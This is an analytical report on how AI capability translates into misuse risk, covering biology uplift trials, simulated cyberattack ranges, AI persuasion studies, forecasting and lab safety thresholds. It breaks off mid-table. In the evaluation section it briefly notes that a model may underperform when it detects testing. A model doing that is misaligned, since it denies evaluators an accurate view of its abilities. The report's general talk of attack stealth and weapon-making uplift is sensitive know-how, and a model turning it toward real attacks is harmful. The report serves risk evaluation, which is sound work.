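P(success) = q · pⁿ

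For a task of 100 steps, the formula gives these success rates:

| Accuracy per step | No bottleneck (q = 1) | Bottleneck (q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 7% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 18% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 20% |

With the bottleneck, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds 11 percentage points to the success rate, but the next tenfold cut in errors adds fewer than two, and no further gain in accuracy can lift success above 20%. The task causes this plateau, so the same system could keep improving at tasks with fewer obstacles.

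A bottleneck does not change the uplift ratio U, because *q* cancels when we divide one success rate by the other. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.99% multiplies successes by 2.7 in both columns, but in 1,000 attempts it adds about 620 successes without the bottleneck and about 125 with it. A laboratory trial that supplies all the equipment may therefore estimate the ratio well while greatly overstating how often real attempts would succeed. If AI also helps people get the equipment, the trial will underestimate the ratio.

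The main dispute is whether *q* is really fixed. We can split it into two parts:

q = q₁ · q₂

Here q₁ covers obstacles that ability can reduce, such as a shortage of money that a better plan would avoid, and q₂ covers obstacles that it cannot, such as pure chance. If q₂ is 0.8 and greater ability raises q₁ from 0.25 to 0.75, the ceiling on success rises from 20% to 60%. Yudkowsky's view that intelligent agents can get around most bottlenecks implies that q₂ is usually close to 1. Chollet's view that circumstances limit people more than intelligence does implies that greater ability seldom raises q₁ much.

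Trying again helps only if the obstacle might be gone the next time. Suppose a nearly perfect system makes five attempts with *q* = 0.2. If *q* reflects luck that varies between attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 67%. If it reflects a lasting lack of equipment, the chance stays at 20%.

### Biology

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), by Ho and Berg of Epoch AI, reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI developers. Many of these tests were sets of written questions, including about 40% of Anthropic's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. AI systems had already outscored human experts on most of the published question sets. Ho and Berg consider a low score good evidence that a system poses little risk, but find a high score hard to interpret because the questions leave out the physical work.

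Sceptics emphasize two physical bottlenecks: manual skill that people acquire only by practising, and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up without attracting attention. Ho and Berg take both seriously but doubt that they are decisive. Expert virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory.

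The last point affects how to interpret *q*. An average of 0.2 could mean that everyone has a 20% chance of having what they need, or that one person in five has everything they need and the rest have nothing. In the second case, that one person faces no bottleneck, so a more capable AI system would help them as much as the formula without *q* predicts.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the physical work directly. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless substitute. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the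 internet plus the leading AI systems of mid-2025 with their safety filters off.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues chose a statistical model that combined all five tasks. With it, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and some harm, but it makes a very large benefit per task unlikely.

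The trial was too small to support strong conclusions about the full sequence. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were far lower, which left only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group was ahead on partial progress, with a larger share of its members reaching each of 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The exception was completing a task that involved analysing DNA sequences, where the AI systems often gave wrong answers. Nobody could complete the core sequence of tasks without this one, so the AI group's lead at other stages did little for its final result. The obstacle was a weakness of the AI systems, not a physical limit, and better systems could remove it. A flat result from one generation of systems can therefore look like a plateau but come from a floor that the next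 generation will pass.

The researchers had expected the manual skills for growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at the task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system, probably because such skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from written advice.

The trial also bears on the idea that AI helps most when it lifts people above a minimum level of ability. Participants who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells, and this relationship was about equally strong without AI (odds ratio 1.95) and with it (1.84). The researchers found no sign that AI helped weaker reasoners more, though such differences are hard to detect with 153 people.

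Hong and colleagues excluded from their trial the work of getting materials and setting up a laboratory, which set much of *q* to 1. Real attempts would also face those obstacles. But a determined attacker might spend far longer than the participants did, as Ho and Berg point out about such trials in general. The trial's AI systems were also more than a year older than current ones, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

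*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is less reassuring. The department announced that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not previously have done. The announcement includes no success rates, so it is hard to tell whether this conflicts with the trial or describes the same modest help on easier tasks.

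The formula with a bottleneck is the most plausible description of biology, but nobody has measured how low *q* is or how much AI could raise it. The trial's results are consistent with a plateau, a floor above the level of mid-2025 systems, or a small continuous benefit.

### Cyber operations

An AI system can carry out a cyberattack without hands or a laboratory, so we might expect fewer physical bottlenecks. The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI systems on simulated company networks. One, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to get from a starting point inside the network to full control, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

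The results below come from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The institute published the May averages only as a chart.

| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
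| GPT-5.5 | chart only | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | chart only | 6 of 10 |

Mythos Preview completed about 40% more steps on average than Opus 4.6. It also completed every step in almost a third of its attempts, which Opus 4.6 never did. An attacker who needs full control of a network would care more about full completions, but one who only wants to steal a file from an early stage might succeed with Opus 4.6.

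Most of the improvement came from the three complete runs. Ten runs averaging 22 steps make 220 steps, and the complete runs account for 96 of them. The other seven runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, little more than the 16 for Opus 4.6. If every step were equally hard and the chance of finishing were 30%, failed runs would stop after about 12 steps on average. They got further than that, so the simulation probably has a difficult stretch around the middle, after which a run has a good chance of reaching the end. This reading is tentative because there were only ten runs per model.

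More computing power also helps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their performance rose by the same amount with each tenfold increase in the computing power used during an attempt, and the researchers observed no plateau. An attacker with a weaker model can therefore partly compensate by spending more on computing power, though each additional dollar brings a smaller gain.

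These simulations leave out the most obvious bottleneck, which is a security team trying to stop the attack. The model also pays no penalty for setting off alarms. Suppose that defenders miss each of 32 steps with a probability of 95% and end the attack as soon as they notice one. Even a perfect attacker would then succeed only

0.95³² ≈ 19%

of the time. This *q* is not fixed, however. If a more capable attacker halved the chance of detection at each step, the success rate would rise to 44%. A small improvement in stealth could therefore matter more than a large improvement in technical skill.

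The institute then built a harder simulation, Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months building the simulation and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

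OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the cybersecurity simulation described in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (2026). Its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all of their completed runs, 11 and 12 respectively. From these results, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is above about 78%. The test was somewhat easier than planned because a configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, though they had no login details.

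A different test shows a less sudden change between the same two generations. The security firm Irregular measures whether models can find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

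GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones, so the difficulty labels do not closely match what is difficult for AI systems. Even so, the same step from one model to the next raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% on Zero Energy, raised it by 15 to 49 points on three levels here, and left it unchanged on the elite tasks. A steep continuous curve can produce all of these results if the tasks differ in difficulty, so the results do not require an absolute floor.

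GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra no longer differ in success on Zero Energy, but the typical cost of a successful run fell from $429 to $168, which could lead to more attempts.

According to the Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than the test showed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is more cautious about real attacks. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told Infosecurity Magazine that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or that it could evade a capable security team. An attacker would also have to get into the network and past the safeguards on public models. But Haigh added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

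The continuous model fits the evidence on undefended networks well. Success has kept rising over several generations of models, and it levels off only on tests that the best models already pass. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026) reports that the institute sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. This suggests that general ability is a relevant measure here. How much active defenders would reduce success is still unknown.

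### Persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human experts are already close to the limit in some fields. They predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They argue that both tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no amount of skill can remove. Narayanan said in an EFF podcast, for example, that no magic piece of text could persuade someone of something they never wanted to believe.

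This claim attributes the plateau to the task, as with the biased coin described earlier. Unlike the plateau in the creativity research, the predicted limit applies to machines as well as people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of skilled persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics and could earn prizes of up to £1,000.

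| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers estimated the effect of each human persuader separately, and the best reached 9.9 points, while AI averaged 13.9. Debaters with years of training did only about a point better than the best amateurs, and eight hours of coaching brought no statistically significant improvement. From the human results alone, the effect of a short conversation might have seemed to plateau at about 10 points.

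Writing speed seems to have limited the coached debaters. AI wrote almost 300 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that speed is an important human limitation but thought it irrelevant in most areas. It mattered a great deal in text conversations. Still, the tie at human speed supports a narrower version of their view, that AI does not yet argue much better than top debaters when it can say no more than they can.

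The number of factual claims seems to explain most of the difference. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. The researchers found that the effect rises with the logarithm of the number of claims. The effect per doubling is then roughly

4.2 / log₂(37/12) ≈ 2.6 points

so each additional claim adds less than the one before, but there was no sign of a plateau within this range. The claims did not have to be true. Accurate and inaccurate ones were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

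In a follow-up with some participants 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. A lasting change in opinion may therefore require repeated conversations, which AI can provide more cheaply than people can.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behaviour by letting participants give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor would not count this as a refutation, because they had already dismissed an earlier test with a £20 bonus, arguing that people often give to charity voluntarily. Their prediction concerns actions that harm the person persuaded, and a £1 donation is weak evidence of whether AI could persuade someone to hand over their savings or help with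 a crime.

Reaching people is another bottleneck. If only 2% of the people a campaign contacts are willing to talk for 14 minutes, raising that share to 4% does as much as doubling the effect of each conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure usually varies far more than persuasiveness. AI may therefore influence people most by making more conversations possible, since campaigns no longer need a person for each one.

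There is strong evidence that persuasiveness in short text conversations between strangers does not plateau at the level of human experts. The evidence fits a continuous model with diminishing returns from additional information. However, the study compared AI with people rather than weaker models with stronger ones, so it does not show how much a further gain in general ability would increase persuasiveness. A plateau is still possible for persuading people to harm themselves.

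### Forecasting

The idea of irreducible error is easier to define in forecasting. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability of π and someone forecasts *f*, the expected score is

π·(1 − π) + (f − π)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and skill can reduce only the second. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, a perfect forecaster's score will average 0.21, and the score of one who says 60% will average 0.22. Very large differences in ability could therefore barely change the score, which is the plateau that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

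But the true probability depends on what information is available. Suppose that better analysis of the same polls could sort such elections into two equally common types, one where the candidate has a 90% chance and one where the chance is 50%. The average is still 70%, but the best possible score improves from 0.21 to

½ · (0.9 × 0.1) + ½ · (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.17

An error that seems irreducible to one forecaster can therefore be avoidable for another who notices more, just as *q* can rise when a more capable planner finds a way around an obstacle. Some error must remain, because many events depend on accidents or on decisions nobody has made yet.

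Experts' forecasts could be more accurate on some questions. Before the biology trial, specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) predicted that 27% of the AI group, or about 21 people, would complete the core tasks. Only four did. Sampling chance cannot plausibly explain so large a gap, so most of the error came from misjudging how difficult the tasks were or how much AI would help. The AI Security Institute was also wrong about how long Zero Energy would last. Neither case shows that an AI system would have predicted better, and neither concerns elections or wars.

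*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". The persuasion study supports part of that verdict, but it is not evidence about geopolitical forecasting. A fair test of forecasting would give AI systems and trained human teams the same questions and information before the events, and continue until hundreds of questions had been settled. If the best AI systems and the best teams reached the same score, and stronger AI systems did no better than weaker ones, that would be good evidence of a plateau. If AI scores kept improving with each generation of models, the human level would not be the limit.

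## What a higher evaluation score means under each model

Developers usually have to judge a new AI system from test scores, before anyone knows how often it would help real attempts to cause harm succeed. How much danger a score implies depends on how ability relates to harm. The table applies each model to three invented test results.

| Test result | Plateau model | Floor model | Continuous model |
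|---|---|---|---|
| The score rises from 20% to 30%, while experts score 45% | Risk rises only if the plateau is above 20% | Risk may rise sharply if the floor is between 20% and 30%, and hardly changes if it is higher | Risk rises |
| The score on a knowledge test rises from 85% to 95% | Risk stays about the same if the plateau is at 85% or lower | Risk may rise sharply if the floor is between 85% and 95%, and hardly changes if it is higher | Risk rises by an amount that depends on the task |
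| A new system scores 98%, the same as the old one | Risk stays about the same if the plateau is within the test's range | The new system may have crossed a floor beyond the test's range | Risk has risen if ability has, but the test cannot show it |

If the floor is below both scores, the floor model makes no prediction.

A gain that stays below expert level may still matter, because experts' scores may not mark the level that a task requires. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts scored only 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about problems in laboratory work. People can evidently be expert virologists and still miss most of the questions. Novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with AI, but scoring above the experts' average did not give them the experts' manual skills. The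 comparison is also uneven, because the experts spent only 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

The rise from 85% to 95% removes two-thirds of the errors. Suppose a task depends on 20 facts. If all 20 have to be right, the chance of success rises from 4% to 36%. If the user can correct mistakes and needs only ten right answers, success is almost certain at either score. The same gain can therefore multiply the risk by about nine or leave it almost unchanged. Factors other than knowledge may also limit success.

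### How a small gain affects a whole population

Under a floor model, slight help does nothing for most people, but it can still greatly increase the number who are able to do a task. Suppose that ability is normally distributed, that a harmful task requires an ability *f* standard deviations above the mean, and that an AI system adds *u* standard deviations to everyone's ability. The share of people who can do the task is

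share = 1 − Φ(f − u)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| Floor | Without AI | Help worth half a standard deviation | Help worth one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.14% | 0.62% | 2.3% |

Help worth half a standard deviation multiplies the number of capable people by 2.9 with the lower floor and by 4.6 with the higher one. In a population of a million, it adds about 44,000 capable people with the lower floor and 4,900 with the higher one. A floor can therefore make small gains matter more, but whether a higher floor strengthens this effect depends on whether we measure the proportional increase or the number of people added.

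Each additional unit of help adds more people than the last until *u* reaches *f*, when half the population can do the task. So a strict floor for each individual produces a smooth, accelerating curve for the population. A researcher who sees only the total number of successes could easily mistake this curve for a continuous relationship between ability and success.

If the floor is 2 standard deviations above the mean, half a standard deviation of help makes people capable only if they were already in the top 7%. SecureBio, an organization that develops biological tests for AI systems, similarly predicts in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that the first people to misuse AI in this way will already be almost capable.

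These results depend on assuming that ability is normally distributed, that everyone gets the same amount of help, and that intent to do harm is unrelated to ability. The normal distribution matters because its upper tail thins out faster and faster. If ability followed an exponential distribution instead, half a standard deviation of help would multiply the number of capable people by 1.65 wherever in the tail the floor was.

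Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives estimates that help to test the other two assumptions. He models the risk that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic, and compares today's risk with a scenario in which AI coaches people through laboratory work and planning. These are his central estimates for people with enough money to try:

| Group | Number of people | Able to make a virus now | Able with AI | Would try each year, now |
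|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with a PhD | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 per million |
| People with a bachelor's degree in STEM | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03 per million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 per million |

If ability is normally distributed within each group, these changes correspond to help worth about 0.6 standard deviations for the biologists, 1.1 for the STEM graduates and 0.8 for the others. Righetti defined the scenario partly by a ten-point gain among STEM graduates and did not measure these differences. That choice matters because, if the graduates received only as much help as the biologists, about 4% of them would be capable instead of 11%.

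Intent matters too. In the AI scenario, the number of capable people grows tenfold, from about 430,000 to 4.3 million, but at the current rates of intent that Righetti assumes, the number who are both capable and willing grows only sixfold. The growth is smaller because he thinks biologists with a PhD are ten times as likely to try as STEM graduates, and most of the newly capable people are not biologists. He also assumes that the rates double in the AI scenario for people without a biology PhD, which raises the growth to elevenfold.

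After allowing for attackers who are stopped and viruses that fail to spread, Righetti estimates that the annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02–1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15–13%). Both estimates are very uncertain. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

The assumption that AI helps everyone equally is even worse if the system does the thinking itself, because everyone who uses it well then has at least the system's ability. A system below the floor makes nobody new capable, but one above it makes all these users capable unless they lack something else. Zhang and colleagues found that AI systems working alone often scored higher than novices using AI, so this could realistically happen on written tasks.

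### What different attackers already have

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes capabilities as steps towards a specific harmful outcome. It compares an attacker's expertise, money, equipment and access to rungs on a ladder, and the outcome becomes feasible when the ladder reaches a gate. AI can supply missing rungs. The height of the gate represents how hard the outcome is to achieve, not how much harm it would do.

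In its simplest form, this is a floor model in which each attacker starts at a different distance from the floor. With *r* for what the attacker already has, *a* for what AI adds and *G* for the height of the gate, the outcome is feasible if

r + a ≥ G

Adding a model's capability to its user's resources implies that more of one can make up for a lack of the other, which is often untrue. As CSIS notes, a model can explain how to enrich uranium but can't supply centrifuges. Someone without the materials therefore gains nothing from a more knowledgeable model, while the same improvement might move a government that has the materials but too little expertise past a threshold.

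In August 2026, researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesized nearly 300 and obtained 16 working viruses. The designs would have been of little use to someone without a laboratory to make and test them.

CSIS therefore recommends comparing what novices, experts, organizations and states can achieve with and without a model. Evaluators should also report which bottleneck the model eases, which physical constraints remain, and whether the model helps defenders too. They should look for changes in speed, scale, reliability and concealment, as well as in who can succeed.

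### When a test runs out of hard questions

Saturation and a plateau can produce similar graphs, but they have different causes. Saturation occurs when scores reach the test's ceiling, as they did on some of the tests in the human studies. A plateau occurs when differences in ability no longer affect the outcome.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test allows. They call it stagnant if the scores are indistinguishable but well below that maximum. Better models or methods may separate the scores on a stagnant test again.

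To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = e^(−R²)

An index *S* near 1 means the gap could easily be noise. Of the 60 language benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the study's cutoff for high saturation.

That count depends on a choice about sample size. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test with *n* questions as if it had only √n. If the best model scores 98% and the fifth-best 96% on 400 questions, the index is 0.87 using 20 questions but only 0.06 using all 400. When they used the full number of questions, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking of benchmarks changed little. The index also does not measure whether scores are near the maximum, so some of the 29 may be stagnant rather than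 saturated.

Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated, because a larger sample can reveal smaller differences. But adding questions of the same difficulty helps little once the best models answer almost all of them correctly. Faulty questions can also keep scores below 100%. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect system may score only 95%.

To find out whether ability has stopped mattering, researchers can give the same models a harder test and also measure how much each one helps people:

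| Does the harder test separate the models? | Do the models differ in uplift? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The old test ran out of hard questions, and ability still matters |
| Yes | No | Ability has reached a plateau, or something else limits success |
| No | Yes | Neither test measures the ability that matters |
| No | No | The models may be equally able, so there is no evidence about a plateau |

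### Whether dangerous-capability tests should be harder

A failed test is reassuring, but a pass is hard to interpret, as Ho and Berg found with written biology questions. More realistic tests have the same weakness. A troubleshooting test doesn't measure whether a novice would know what to ask, and a trial in an equipped laboratory doesn't measure how hard it is to obtain supplies.

Supporters of harder tests worry that developers will increase the difficulty gradually and that AI systems will pass every available test before anyone agrees on what would prove danger. They would prefer to first decide what result would justify costly safeguards, then build a test that could produce it. Ho and Berg also think that reducing uncertainty about biological risk may require harder evaluations.

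We can check the argument with Bayes' rule. Suppose that 10% of new systems can give seriously dangerous help and that an easy and a hard test have these invented properties:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems that pass | 99% | 70% |
| Other systems that pass | 60% | 2% |
| Chance that a system is dangerous if it passes | 15% | 80% |
| Chance that a system is dangerous if it fails | 0.3% | 3% |

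A pass on the easy test raises the probability of danger only from 10% to 15%, while a fail lowers it to 0.3%. This supports the claim that failing an easy test is reassuring but passing it proves little. Passing the hard test is much stronger evidence of danger, but failing it is about ten times less reassuring than failing the easy test, because some dangerous systems fail the hard test. Developers therefore need both easy and hard tests.

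A failed test is also reassuring only if the testers got the best performance from the system. SecureBio points out that test scores are usually lower bounds, because better tools, instructions or further training could improve them, and a model may perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested. Suppose poor testing causes one in five systems that should pass to fail. The chance that a system that fails the easy test is dangerous then rises from 0.3% to about 4%.

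Whether a system is dangerous depends on the attacker. A system that fails to help novices may still supply the one piece of knowledge that an expert lacks. Under the continuous model, waiting until a system passes a hard test also means accepting all the smaller increases in risk before then. The case for harder tests is therefore strongest if there is a threshold and the test measures ability close to it.

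### Measuring how uplift changes with ability

A trial of one AI system gives only one point on the curve of uplift against ability. To find the curve's shape, researchers need several generations of AI systems, people with different levels of skill, graded outcomes and a comparison group without AI.

The comparison group affects the possible results. Ho and Berg noticed that Anthropic set a level of concern at five times the performance of people using the internet, which was 25% in its trial. Five times 25% is 125%. If scores cannot exceed 100%, the uplift ratio cannot exceed

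U = 1 / 0.25 = 4

however capable the system is. Anthropic did not publish the scoring scale, so higher scores may have been possible. But whenever the scale does have a maximum, the ratio will level off even if the system keeps improving.

The measured benefit of AI also depends on what the comparison group already has. Zhang and colleagues found that AI improved novices' results on seven of eight sets of biology tasks. The exception was a virology task in which everyone received the most important research paper. People without AI scored 58% and people with AI scored 53%, perhaps because the paper already supplied what AI would otherwise have added. Across all the tasks, average accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, an uplift ratio of roughly 3.4. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio.

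Past trials contain a few comparisons between generations. A table by Vaccaro and colleagues gives uplift ratios from Anthropic's tests on reconstructing a virus:

| Model | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 |

The smaller second gain could easily reflect noise or a change in the trial rather than diminishing returns. In Anthropic's separate trials on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in another, a difference larger than either gain in the table. Anthropic did not report how many people took part.

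Three generations would be too few to find a bend, even with precise measurements, because a line with one bend has four unknowns: its starting height, two slopes and the position of the bend. Researchers need more than four levels of ability to test such a line. They could get these by including older and smaller models, or by varying the tools and computing power that each model can use, which Vaccaro and colleagues already recommend for finding the conditions in which uplift is greatest.

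As in human studies, establishing a plateau requires very large trials. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. Suppose 20% of participants succeed with either of two generations of AI, and a difference of less than five percentage points counts as a plateau. To have a 95% chance of confirming the plateau, a trial would need about 1,700 people per generation, far more than the biology trial had.

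Comparing people with different levels of skill would help distinguish the models. If there is a floor, new generations of AI should help people just below it first and complete novices last. If there is a plateau, experts should stop gaining first because they are closest to it. Under the continuous model, every group should keep gaining. Zhang and colleagues tested novices with and without AI but tested experts only without it, so the study cannot show whether AI would have helped experts too. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that previous biology experience changed the benefit of AI, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large difference.

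For the reasons that came up in the dispute over emergent abilities, trials should record both partial progress and complete successes.

If a trial also tests the AI system alone, researchers can calculate what Vaccaro and colleagues call a synergy ratio,

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

which compares people using AI with whichever does better alone, the people or the AI system. On a test of molecular biology, the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues scored 25% with AI, while the best AI system scored 49% alone, so *S* was about 0.5. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, it was about 0.7. It was 1.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, but a few participants had found some of those questions online.

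When *S* is below 1, people fail to use much of the system's ability. A better system may then add little uplift, which would look like a plateau in ability. Uplift from the same system could also rise if people learned when to rely on its answers.

SecureBio estimates that a large laboratory trial costs millions of dollars, while developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands. It therefore proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", test results that reliably track how much a system helps people. If a system warned participants about a common mistake that its predecessor had failed to mention, it should score higher on a good benchmark. As with the benchmark forecasts described earlier, researchers would still need occasional trials in case the relationship between scores and uplift changed at a floor or a plateau.

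Where data are missing, some researchers ask experts to estimate the curve. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts estimate a value for each part of a risk model at five levels of AI capability, discuss their answers and then revise them. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) applies a similar approach to scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and calls the result preliminary. With five levels, experts can describe a floor, a plateau or a steady rise, whereas a straight-line forecast assumes the shape in advance. But the experts' estimates could be wrong, and specialists greatly overestimated how many people would complete the biology trial. Measuring uplift at even two of the five levels would show whether the experts' curve was roughly right at those levels.

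## Where safety frameworks draw their capability thresholds

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published safety frameworks each set a lower and a higher policy threshold for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's framework uses the same two levels for cyberattacks.

### The levels now in use

Anthropic calls its lower level CB-1 and its higher level CB-2, while OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical. The table summarizes the definitions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

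| Level | What a system at this level can do |
|---|---|
| CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them |
| CB-2 | Replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop and use a new weapon |
| High, biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats |
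| Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat without human help when connected to equipment |
| High, cyber | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of important flaws |
| Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal |

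At CB-1, Anthropic applies its "ASL-3" safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model. At CB-2, it covers more kinds of use with protections that are at least as strong. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High system. For a Critical system, it also requires them during development and promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

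OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for measuring help to novices, and Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed baselines like these matter if danger grows gradually. If each generation of AI makes a novice 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the last one did, then after five generations the novice is 1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7 times as likely to succeed as with the original tools. Comparing each generation only with the previous one would show an uplift of 1.3 every time.

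Both companies also have thresholds for the automation of AI research, which they define partly by speed. A system reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold can be reached in more than one way, including if AI capabilities advance at twice the expected rate, plausibly because of automated research. Both figures are cut-offs on a continuous scale.

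### Decisions since 2025

The table lists the main decisions about weapons and cyberattacks. The entries on Astra come from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra*, and the last entry comes from Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

| Date | Decision | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | It could not clearly rule out that the model needed them |
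| August 2025 | OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology | Precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm |
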